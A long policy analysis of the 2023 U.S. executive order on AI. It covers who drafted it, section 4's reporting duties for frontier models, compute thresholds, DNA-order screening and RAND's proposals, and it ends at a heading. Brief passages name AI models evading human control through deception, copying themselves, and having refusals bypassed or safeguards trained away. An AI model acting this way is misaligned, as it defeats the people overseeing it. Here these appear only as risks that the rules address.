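Publication is a reasonable test of whether companies kept their promise to report, but a poorer test of the safety work itself, because each company chose what to measure and disclose. Buchanan indirectly acknowledged this problem when he described the order, saying that the administration had used the Defense Production Act "to make sure they're actually doing the safety tests" and that developers now had to give the government much more detailed information than they had promised to publish.

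The order carried several of the July promises further. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their red-team results to the Commerce Department, along with the measures they took to protect model weights. This was a legal duty to disclose, and Buchanan stressed that the order did not limit what companies could build. On watermarking, Biden could only ask Commerce for guidance on labelling, which companies could ignore. The drafters thus had a text that the leading companies had already accepted, and they added legal force where they could find a statute to support it.

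### What the different camps wanted

Politico suggested that the order was long because the White House was trying to "paper over" tension between rival factions in Washington, some with considerable influence in the Democratic Party. The passage, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), called the 111-page typescript a "laundry list." Both the technology industry and its critics had quickly supported the order, which fits this theory, because a long list of tasks can give each side something without settling which tasks matter most.

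National security officials dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and the most capable models. Landers and Barr reported that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead in developing national security recommendations. Commerce regulates exports and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, while Homeland Security helps protect power grids and other essential services. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also had expertise, but the order mostly concerned civilian technology.

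The economic staff had a domestic agenda. Kelly worked for Brainard at the National Economic Council. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes her as leading efforts on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. These subjects overlap with civil rights because software that screens job applicants or tenants can affect both a person's income and their right to equal treatment.

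*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that labour and civil rights groups put significant pressure on the White House. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, which met officials during the drafting, wanted the government to hold "tech billionaires accountable". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's earlier principles on AI, said that the use of AI by police and border agencies was one of the hardest problems inside the government. Facial recognition performs unevenly across racial groups, and police have made mistaken arrests after relying on it.

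Jon Keegan wrote in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) that some industry executives had "practically begged" for regulation, and cited OpenAI's Sam Altman's testimony to Congress in May. This support made it easier for the White House to require safety reports from a few large developers. It did less to settle arguments about policing, hiring and housing, where the organisations that use AI often matter more than the companies that build it.

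These accounts cover what each office worked on and what outside groups asked for, but include much less about what officials said to one another in the meetings. For example, Kelly was responsible for privacy, but that does not show that the economic staff wanted stronger privacy rules than the final text contains, or that the national security staff resisted them.

### The cabinet discussions and the October review

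The drafting continued through the summer. In August, Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) named Prabhakar as one of the experts Biden consulted on AI and reported her promise that new safeguards would come "fast". The cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and the science council devoted two meetings to it.

Biden gave his staff two conflicting instructions. Zients recalled him saying that "we can't move at a normal government pace" and had to move as fast as the technology or faster. A White House official told Landers and Barr that Biden had also asked his advisers to take the time they needed. They finished about six months after the demonstration of ChatGPT, which is quick for an order that assigns work to most of the government.

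On Thursday, October 26, Biden met his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalize the text. Boak and O'Brien reported that the meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70, although Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the election of a new House speaker. The length suggests that he did more than approve a finished document, but it is unknown what he changed, if anything.

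There is better evidence for Biden's influence on particular subjects. Aides said that fake images and audio had led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. He also worried that criminals would phone older people in a relative's voice and ask for money. Reed said that voice-cloning software needed only three seconds of a recording, and that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". At Camp David, the two men had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the president had found plenty more to worry about in it.

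These stories come from the president's own staff, in interviews timed for the signing, when they had a strong incentive to present him as curious and in command. Still, the account of his concerns is specific, and the order does contain instructions on watermarking and fraud. A White House official's broader statement that Biden was involved "at every turn" is harder to verify.

Biden signed the order on October 30 in the East Room, in front of about 200 people who worked on AI. Buchanan recalled that Biden returned to the lectern afterwards to tell them that the government would need all their help. The next day Biden met with the four senators leading work on AI legislation. Buchanan also attended and was surprised by how well the two parties cooperated.

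### Rival claims to the credit

After the signing, people and institutions credited different officials. Many of the descriptions come from announcements and biographies, such as Tech Policy Press' short biography *Bruce Reed*. When Reed left government, Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* announced his new job and noted that Politico had called him Biden's "AI Whisperer". The most useful contemporary description of Buchanan is the notice for *The TL;DR on Biden's AI EO* (2023), a Politico podcast released the day after the signing.

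| Person | Description | Who gave it | Position and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | "led a government-wide policy effort" behind the commitments and the order | Common Sense Media | His new employer, which he had also worked with from 2015 to 2020 |
| Reed | "oversaw national AI policy" | Tech Policy Press | A contributor's biography |
| Prabhakar | The order might not have happened without her | TIME | A profile for a list of influential people, with Prabhakar as its main witness |
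| Obama | "helped draft" the policy | Landers and Barr | Reporters relying mainly on unnamed aides to Obama and Biden |
| Kelly | "a driving force behind the domestic components" | Commerce Department | The department that had just appointed her |
| Kelly | "a key partner in the executive order" | Buchanan, to the Washington AI Network | A colleague who depended on her institute to carry out the order |
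| Buchanan | "one of the order's architects" | Politico | A news outlet introducing its guest |

Most of these descriptions are compatible, since one senior official can lead the work while another takes charge of the domestic provisions and a former president gives advice. They conflict mainly over who led. Buchanan's publisher gives him the leading role in AI policy, and Common Sense Media gives much the same role to Reed.

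Reed has a better claim than Buchanan to having been in charge of the order. He outranked Buchanan and attended the May meeting with the company chiefs, which took place before Buchanan's appointment. Biden also named the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's post, as chair of a new White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work under the order. This is stronger evidence than a later employer's announcement because Biden assigned the responsibility at the time, in a legal document. But Reed did not necessarily write much of the text. A deputy chief of staff normally leaves most drafting to people with more time and more specialised knowledge, and Buchanan had both.

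TIME's case for Prabhakar rests largely on the demonstration. She was there and describes it in detail, but she explains how Biden became interested and says little about how his staff turned that interest into instructions. In the same profile, TIME writes that her work "really started after the order was issued". That seems too strong, since Fortune reported in August that she was already helping to guide policy, but it still makes her an unlikely principal author.

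The claim that Obama "helped draft" the order is probably too strong. An Obama aide told Landers and Barr that Obama had met leaders of AI companies and pressed them on bias and discrimination as well as national security. He also consulted academics and campaigners, and discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Zients, the only named person in the article to praise him, called his advice "critical". The Blaze, summarising an NBC News report, added that Biden had asked Obama to help and that Obama stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. These accounts describe Obama giving advice and persuading people, but not writing or editing a provision. Aides to both men also had a political reason to show them working together, because Biden was seeking re-election.

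The evidence for Kelly's role is unusually broad. Reed, Brainard and Prabhakar all praised her when the Commerce Department announced her appointment, and Reed and Brainard mentioned her work on the order. People say generous things on such occasions, and Brainard was Kelly's superior. Reed's praise carries somewhat more weight because Kelly worked in a different office. An administration official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Kelly started to call herself "the" driving force behind the order but corrected herself to "one of the driving forces".

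Buchanan became one of the main people explaining the order to the public. He appeared on Politico's podcast and described the administration's hopes for AI in science to Casey Newton for Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*. The White House would not have sent him unless he knew the text well. But journalists tend to describe the people they interview as important, and officials who do not give interviews get less credit. Buchanan's prominence after the signing may also partly reflect his talent for explaining things.

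His remark that "the same people" wrote the administration's AI documents needs some qualification. The question he was answering at CSIS included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and moments later Buchanan credited that document to Alondra Nelson and her team at OSTP. Two officials who had helped write it, Venkatasubramanian and Alexander Macgillivray, had left the government before Biden signed the order. The remark is more plausible for the order and the memorandum, which the White House prepared within a year of each other.

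### Signs of each office in the text

The strongest clues in the order's text concern the chief of staff's office. Biden made the deputy chief of staff for policy (Reed's post) chair of the AI Council and jointly responsible, with the national security adviser, for preparing the memorandum. The two offices would have had to agree on that arrangement, and it gave the chief of staff's office a share in a document that the NSC might otherwise have controlled.

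National security concerns are most visible in the section on safety and security, which includes reporting requirements for AI developers and measures against biological weapons. An official told reporters before the signing that safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines. The NSC staff, Commerce, Homeland Security and Buchanan are all likely sources of these provisions. Buchanan's work on cybersecurity and computing power makes him a plausible author of some of them, but several of his colleagues had similar expertise.

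OSTP's influence is clearest in the rules for the government's own use of AI. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management, to set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. He named the Blueprint as one source for these safeguards, and Buchanan told CSIS that much of the Blueprint's vision became more concrete, though narrower, in the order. Biden also told OSTP to write a framework that companies making DNA to order could use to screen out dangerous requests.

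OMB was already working on guidance for agencies' use of AI when the drafting of the order began in earnest. In July the White House said OMB would soon release a draft of the guidance, and OMB released it on November 1, two days after the order was signed. This part of the order probably gave a deadline and greater authority to an existing project, so it is difficult to credit to any of the people in the table.

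The provisions on competition, workers, consumers and privacy match Kelly's responsibilities at the National Economic Council. The Commerce Department named the same subjects when it described her part in the order, which is some direct evidence of the connection. On civil rights, Biden directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement against discrimination involving AI. Possible sources of the civil rights provisions are Rice's former office, the Domestic Policy Council, as well as the Justice Department and the outside groups that had lobbied for such measures.

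An assignment of this kind shows who had to do the work, who may not be the person or office that asked for it. An office can write its own instructions or receive them over its objections. Several offices can also rewrite the same sentence until no one can fairly claim to have written it.

The public record does not show who first proposed using the Defense Production Act, who wrote the definition of a dual-use foundation model or who chose the reporting thresholds, although RAND also contributed to this part of the order. The White House did not publish its drafts or the departments' comments on them. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting Biden's records in January 2030, but a president may keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office, or until January 2037 for Biden.

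## How the order defined and regulated frontier models

Biden's rules for frontier models are in section 4 of the order, which covers the safety and security of AI and has eight parts in the Federal Register text. Most of the order gives federal agencies tasks such as writing guidance or studying a problem, but in section 4 Biden also told the Commerce Department to demand information from private companies.

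| Part | Subject | Main tasks | Deadline after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Standards and testing | NIST writes guidelines for developing and red-teaming AI. The Energy Department plans tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. | 270 days |
| 4.2 | Frontier models, computing clusters and cloud services | Commerce requires reports from developers and owners of clusters, and proposes rules for cloud companies. | 90 days, or 180 for identity checks |
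| 4.3 | Critical infrastructure and cyber defence | Agencies assess risks to services such as power and banking. The Defense and Homeland Security departments try out AI that finds software flaws. | 90 to 270 days |
| 4.4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Homeland Security reports on how people could misuse AI. OSTP writes a framework for screening DNA orders. | 180 days |
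| 4.5 | AI-generated content | Commerce reports on ways to label and detect it. | 240 days |
| 4.6 | Models with openly available weights | Commerce consults the public and reports to the president. | 270 days |
| 4.7 | Government data | Officials write guidelines for checking whether public data could help someone make weapons. | 270 days |
| 4.8 | The national security memorandum | White House staff submit a draft to the president. | 270 days |

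Biden intended some of these tasks to lead to stricter rules. He asked Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, release and use of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. He also told White House officials to work towards requiring operators of critical infrastructure to follow security guidelines.

### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The term "dual-use" comes from export control law, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Biden applied it to AI models that have all of these features:

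- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without labels added by people.
- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

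The definition gives three examples of dangerous abilities. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets, or evade human control through deception. The last was a more speculative concern in 2023 than the other two, and its inclusion in a legal definition suggests that the drafters were aware of worries about future models.

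The order's definition covered models even if they had safeguards against misuse. A chatbot that refused to explain how to grow a dangerous virus would still meet the definition if it could give a useful answer without the safeguard. Users sometimes find ways around refusals, and anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards with further training.

A company can check most of these features before it begins training, but it can judge danger only by testing the finished model. Even then, its staff may disagree about whether a risk is serious. A definition based on danger alone would have left each developer to decide whether the rules applied to its model. To avoid this, the drafters added numerical thresholds for computing power.

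### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to, so it began before the model existed. A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests and explain what it had done to meet safety objectives.

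NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, but Commerce had to start requiring reports after 90. For the months in between, Biden listed the subjects that companies had to cover. They had to report any tests of whether a model:

- made it easier to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- could find software flaws and write programs to exploit them
- could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
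- could copy itself or spread.

These subjects closely match the dangers that companies had agreed to test for in July 2023.

The rule for this period covered only testing "that the company has conducted". A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself could comply by reporting that it had no results. Buchanan therefore overstated the rule slightly when he said the administration had used the Defense Production Act to make sure companies were doing safety tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper that supports this part of the order, refers more cautiously to "pressure" to conduct tests. The pressure was probably real, since a leading developer would not have wanted to tell the government it had skipped an obvious test.

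Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Officials could use these reports to identify who was able to train a frontier model, including organisations that had not announced plans to do so.

### The thresholds

Biden left the final thresholds to the commerce secretary, who had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and update the thresholds regularly. Interim thresholds applied until the secretary acted.

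| Subject | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models that learn primarily from biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second |

The threshold is a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequence data, which means the letters of genes or the building blocks of proteins. This is presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in biology without being able to do much else. A biological model trained with as much computing power as GPT-3 would have used about three times the threshold amount.

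The biological threshold did not fit the definition well. A model trained mostly on proteins is not trained on broad data, and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Biden still required reports on "any model" above the threshold. He also left "primarily" undefined, so a developer that mixed genetic sequences with ordinary text would not have known exactly when the stricter limit applied.

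### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, shows how high the general threshold was. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15.6 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction. The other four calculate how to change the parameter to improve the prediction.

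Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI models, gives the same figure for Llama, 38 per cent of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens, or train a model with more than a trillion parameters on the same data. Llama was one of the largest models of its time, but Meta did not have to report it under the general threshold.

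A cluster with a theoretical speed of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations if it ran at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 per cent of that speed, training would take 29 days.

Such a cluster would need about 330,000 chips at the performance limit of the October 2022 export controls. Nvidia's later H100 is roughly three times as fast, so about 100,000 of them would be enough. By September 2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At full speed it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours.

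A company could also exceed the threshold for models without exceeding the one for clusters. A cluster with a maximum speed of only 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would take about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of that speed, which is realistic because some leading developers have trained models for more than 100 days. The developer would have had to report the model, but the owner would not have had to report the cluster.

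### Foreign customers of cloud services

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them over the internet. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. At a minimum, each report would identify the customer and disclose the training run.

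Biden extended the planned rules to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, since a customer could otherwise avoid being reported by buying through one of them. A reseller would have to report the same kind of training to its American supplier, which would pass the information to Commerce. If the reseller refused, the supplier would have to stop it from offering the service.

Commerce also had 180 days to propose identity checks for resellers' foreign customers. Resellers would keep records including each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Commerce could exempt resellers that already followed good security practices.

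Until Commerce set its own test, a model counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster above the reporting threshold. A customer could therefore have avoided the rule by renting a smaller cluster for several months.

Biden used a different law for these measures, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. He relied on an emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Cloud companies would have to submit reports only after Commerce had proposed regulations and put them into force.

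### Orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a chosen sequence, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. The concern was that AI could help people with less training work out what to order and how to use it.

Biden gave OSTP 180 days to write a framework for screening orders. The framework had to include criteria for recognising dangerous sequences, standard ways of checking customers, and a process for reporting suspicious activity to law enforcement. NIST would work with the industry on technical specifications and on how to safely manage databases of dangerous sequences. Homeland Security would then test the screening and report the results every year.

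Biden's order used federal research money as an incentive for manufacturers to screen purchases of synthetic DNA, but did not require them to. Within 180 days of the framework's completion, agencies that funded life sciences research had to make their grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could show this with a signed statement. American universities depend heavily on federal grants, so a manufacturer that refused to screen would have lost many customers. But a privately funded buyer could still have used a supplier that did no screening.

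Biden also ordered two studies of the wider danger. Homeland Security had to consult AI companies and outside testers and assess how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. That study would cover models trained on biological data and whether the government's own data on pathogens could make such models more dangerous. Both studies also had to cover how AI could reduce the threat.

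### Models with openly released weights

Some developers, including Meta, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the models closely, and small companies can adapt them without paying to train their own. But the developer cannot recall the weights if someone finds a dangerous use for them, and users can remove the safeguards.

Biden did not restrict the publication of model weights. He gave Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics and the public and send him a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the benefits for innovation and safety research as well as the risks, and consider voluntary, regulatory and international measures. Companies did, however, have to report their security measures for weights they kept private. The drafters evidently agreed that frontier models' weights should be protected from theft, but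 had not settled whether developers should be free to publish them.

### Why Biden used the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to give the government safety information, but the Defense Production Act already allowed the president to demand information and reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also expressly allowed studies of whether American industry could support the national defence. Obama had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department in 2012, and its Bureau of Industry and Security regularly used it to survey important industries. The bureau could therefore question AI companies within three months, while a new law might have taken years.

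Biden used the Defense Production Act's powers to collect information, not its better-known power to have the government's orders filled before a manufacturer's other orders. Commerce could find out that a company was planning a very large model, but it could not use these powers to require a licence, stop the training, prevent the model's release or set a safety standard that the model had to pass. Buchanan's statement that the order did not limit what companies could develop is accurate on this point.

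The public would have learned little from the reports, because the Act bars officials from publishing business information collected this way unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence.

Opponents of the order argued that Biden had stretched a law on wartime production to cover a mostly civilian technology. The Act's wording gives them some support. Its definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", but does not mention AI or computing. Any information the government demands under the Act must also be necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering it.

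Commerce gave its reasons in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and Commerce expected them to need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. Commerce asked about tests on biological weapons and self-replication because officials also needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies armed with similar models.

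Commerce had a good case for an occasional survey, because the Act specifically allows industrial studies and gives the president discretion over what information is needed, but its case for regular reports with no end date was weaker. Self-replication tests are also rather loosely connected to military supply. Buchanan had publicly explained the use of the Act as a way to check on safety testing, whereas Commerce's legal argument began with the needs of weapons makers. The two explanations are compatible, but the law the administration had chosen required it to rely on the second. No court ruled on the legal question before Trump revoked the order.

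### What Commerce collected and proposed

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau has kept their answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies disclosed anything they had not already announced.

On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reporting. The proposed rule was issued under the name of Thea Kendler, who had also presented the 2022 chip controls. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau by a fixed date if it planned to cross a threshold in the next six months. For example, a notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would reply with detailed questions about training, security and safety tests, and the company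 would have 30 days to answer.

A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The rule covered universities, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but not developers based entirely abroad.

The bureau kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but added some technical details. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company might otherwise have counted them as one and halved its total. The bureau defined training to include fine-tuning as well as the initial run. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

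The bureau proposed larger changes to the test for clusters. It dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by spreading them across several buildings. It raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that a cluster's speed be measured without sparsity, a technique in which chips skip some calculations involving zeros. Chip manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that sparsity allows, so the same cluster could otherwise have had two ratings.

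The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that replying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is a small burden for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. The public had until October 11 to comment, and the rule was still a proposal at the end of 2024.

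### How many models have passed the threshold

When Biden signed the order, the general threshold was above every known model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*. That September, the Commerce Department still thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all" models in use. The drafters had left out existing models, as they had in the voluntary commitments.

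xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above the threshold in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The institute put it at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. By its own account, its most reliable estimates are accurate to within a factor of three, so Grok 3 would probably be above the threshold even if the estimate is too high. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run.

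Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have passed the threshold, with training compute likely between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Two other models very probably have, and the true number is almost certainly higher. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would have passed it by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

There is no official count for 2026 to compare with these projections, and unofficial counts have become harder to make. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, amount of data or training time for several of their largest models. The order would have given the government this kind of information directly.

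### Whether computing power is a good measure of risk

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as arbitrary and the focus on operations as misplaced. It argues that developers can achieve more with the same computing power by using better model designs or skipping unnecessary calculations in training. A model below the threshold could therefore be as capable, and as dangerous, as an older one above it.

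Developments in 2025 gave this criticism more weight. OpenAI used less computing power in the initial stage of training GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It got better results by doing more of the later training that taught the model to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-5 may have stayed below the threshold unless the later stages added a great deal. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but was not clearly better than its rivals. Stanford HAI reports that an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters matched Grok 4 on several tests because its developers had chosen their data carefully.

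*Training Compute Thresholds* defends the measure as a first filter. It argues that a threshold only has to identify the models officials should ask about, and that they can then judge the danger from test results. Developers know in advance how much computing power they will use, and using more costs more, so students and small companies are unlikely to reach the threshold by accident. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends computing power as an initial measure, while noting that data quality and model design also affect what a model can do.

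This is a good defence against the objection that the threshold catches harmless models, since their developers only have to do some paperwork. It is less persuasive about dangerous models that the threshold misses. Developers below the threshold don't have to report test results, so the later stages of the process cannot correct the error. The threshold worked best in 2023, when a few rich companies were building the most capable models mainly by adding computing power. It became less reliable as they found other ways to improve their models.

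A fixed computing threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, when the threshold would cover many ordinary models as well as exceptional ones.

The same paper considers a threshold that moves with the largest model of the day. A rule for every model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover about 15 models a year, with little change over time. But developers might not know whether the rule applied to them, because their competitors keep their figures secret. Biden chose a fixed number that Commerce could revise, which was easier to follow but depended on officials keeping it up to date.

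What companies report is also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no government has an independent technical way to confirm how much computing power went into a model. A company might split training across several sites, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Commerce could have used its powers to inspect records and question staff under oath, but it would first have needed a reason to suspect a particular company.

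Legislators elsewhere have also used computing power to decide which models to regulate. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it. California adopted Biden's figure of 10²⁶ for its law on frontier models. The California Department of Technology explains that the total includes fine-tuning and other later changes. Counting these partly addresses the problem that GPT-5 raised. New York amended its own law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

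### Present harms

Some critics of frontier-model rules think speculative dangers distract governments from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants or tenants. Biden gave civil rights its own section in the order.

Section 7 gave agencies a long list of tasks. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring that uses AI. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to explain how existing laws applied to tenant screening and online housing advertisements. The Department of Health and Human Services had to plan how states should use automated systems in public benefits, including how to detect unjust denials and let people appeal to a human. The attorney general had to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction.

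These tasks were less strict than the rules for frontier models. Commerce had 90 days to impose a duty on developers. On policing, by contrast, Biden asked for a report on recommended practices within a year. His instruction to prevent discrimination in federal benefits did not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement work. He could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to act.

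The law partly explains the difference. Landlords, lenders and employers were already subject to laws such as the Fair Housing Act, whether or not they used AI, so agencies could explain and enforce existing duties. Frontier developers had no comparable duty to report until Biden created one. The computing threshold would also have done little against discrimination, since a program that ranks tenants may need only a tiny fraction of a frontier model's computing power.

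Until NIST finished its guidance, the order required companies to report test results on weapons, hacking, control of tools and self-replication, but not on bias. The drafters could easily have included bias, since the leading companies had promised in July 2023 to test their models for it as well as for dangerous abilities, and the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

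## The role of RAND and of staff with donor-funded ties

Some critics argue that the order's concern with frontier models came from outside the government, through researchers and officials whose institutions depended on one wealthy donor. These critics often treat three claims as one: that outsiders proposed parts of the text, that donors chose the people who worked on it, and that donors or AI companies dictated the policy. Accepting one claim does not require accepting the others, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

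The donor is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Many effective altruists worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and the organisation has long funded work on that risk.

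### RAND's proposals before the order

RAND has worked for the American government for about 75 years. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined in 2022 after leaving the White House. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny at OSTP and the NSC. At the NSC, Alstott was director for technology and national security, a title Buchanan also held. Matheny and Alstott were outside the government in 2023, but they had recently worked in the same offices as some of the people drafting the order.

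Alstott at first wanted much stricter rules than Biden adopted. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 13, 2023) describes an email he sent that April to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He called the plan "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

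RAND's other proposals were public. On June 22, 2023, Matheny told a House committee that companies should have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, models with more than 100 billion parameters, and training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Biden's order used the same 10²⁶ figure four months later.

*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on September 19, about six weeks before the executive order was signed. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote that the order "captures all six", but a comparison of the two texts does not support that claim.

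| Alstott's recommendation | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, keep them secure and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Owners report large clusters. Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies, covering only their foreign customers. |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations maintain responsible security | Developers above the same threshold report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
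| Independent assessors review frontier models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests. Commerce cannot hold a model back. |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Section 4 has no such safe harbour |
| Companies that synthesise DNA, or sell machines that do, check their customers | OSTP's framework includes customer checks, but only researchers with federal grants have to use suppliers that follow it |
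| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening, with no set length and no duty on privately funded buyers |

The order has clear but weaker counterparts to four of the six recommendations. Biden left out the safe harbour and the most powerful measure, a review that could stop a model's release.

The numbers also differ, apart from the 10²⁶ threshold. Biden's order set a threshold for clusters equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. It also set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, which neither man mentioned. If the drafters started with RAND's proposals, they changed them considerably.

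RAND probably influenced the order's threshold for models, since Matheny's testimony used the same figure of 10²⁶, but the testimony alone cannot prove it. Matheny may have suggested the number to the White House, or he and the drafters may have taken it from the same discussions among specialists. Officials had other sources for the rest of the reporting rule, since the leading companies had already agreed in July to test for dangerous abilities and protect unreleased weights.

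### RAND's part in the drafting

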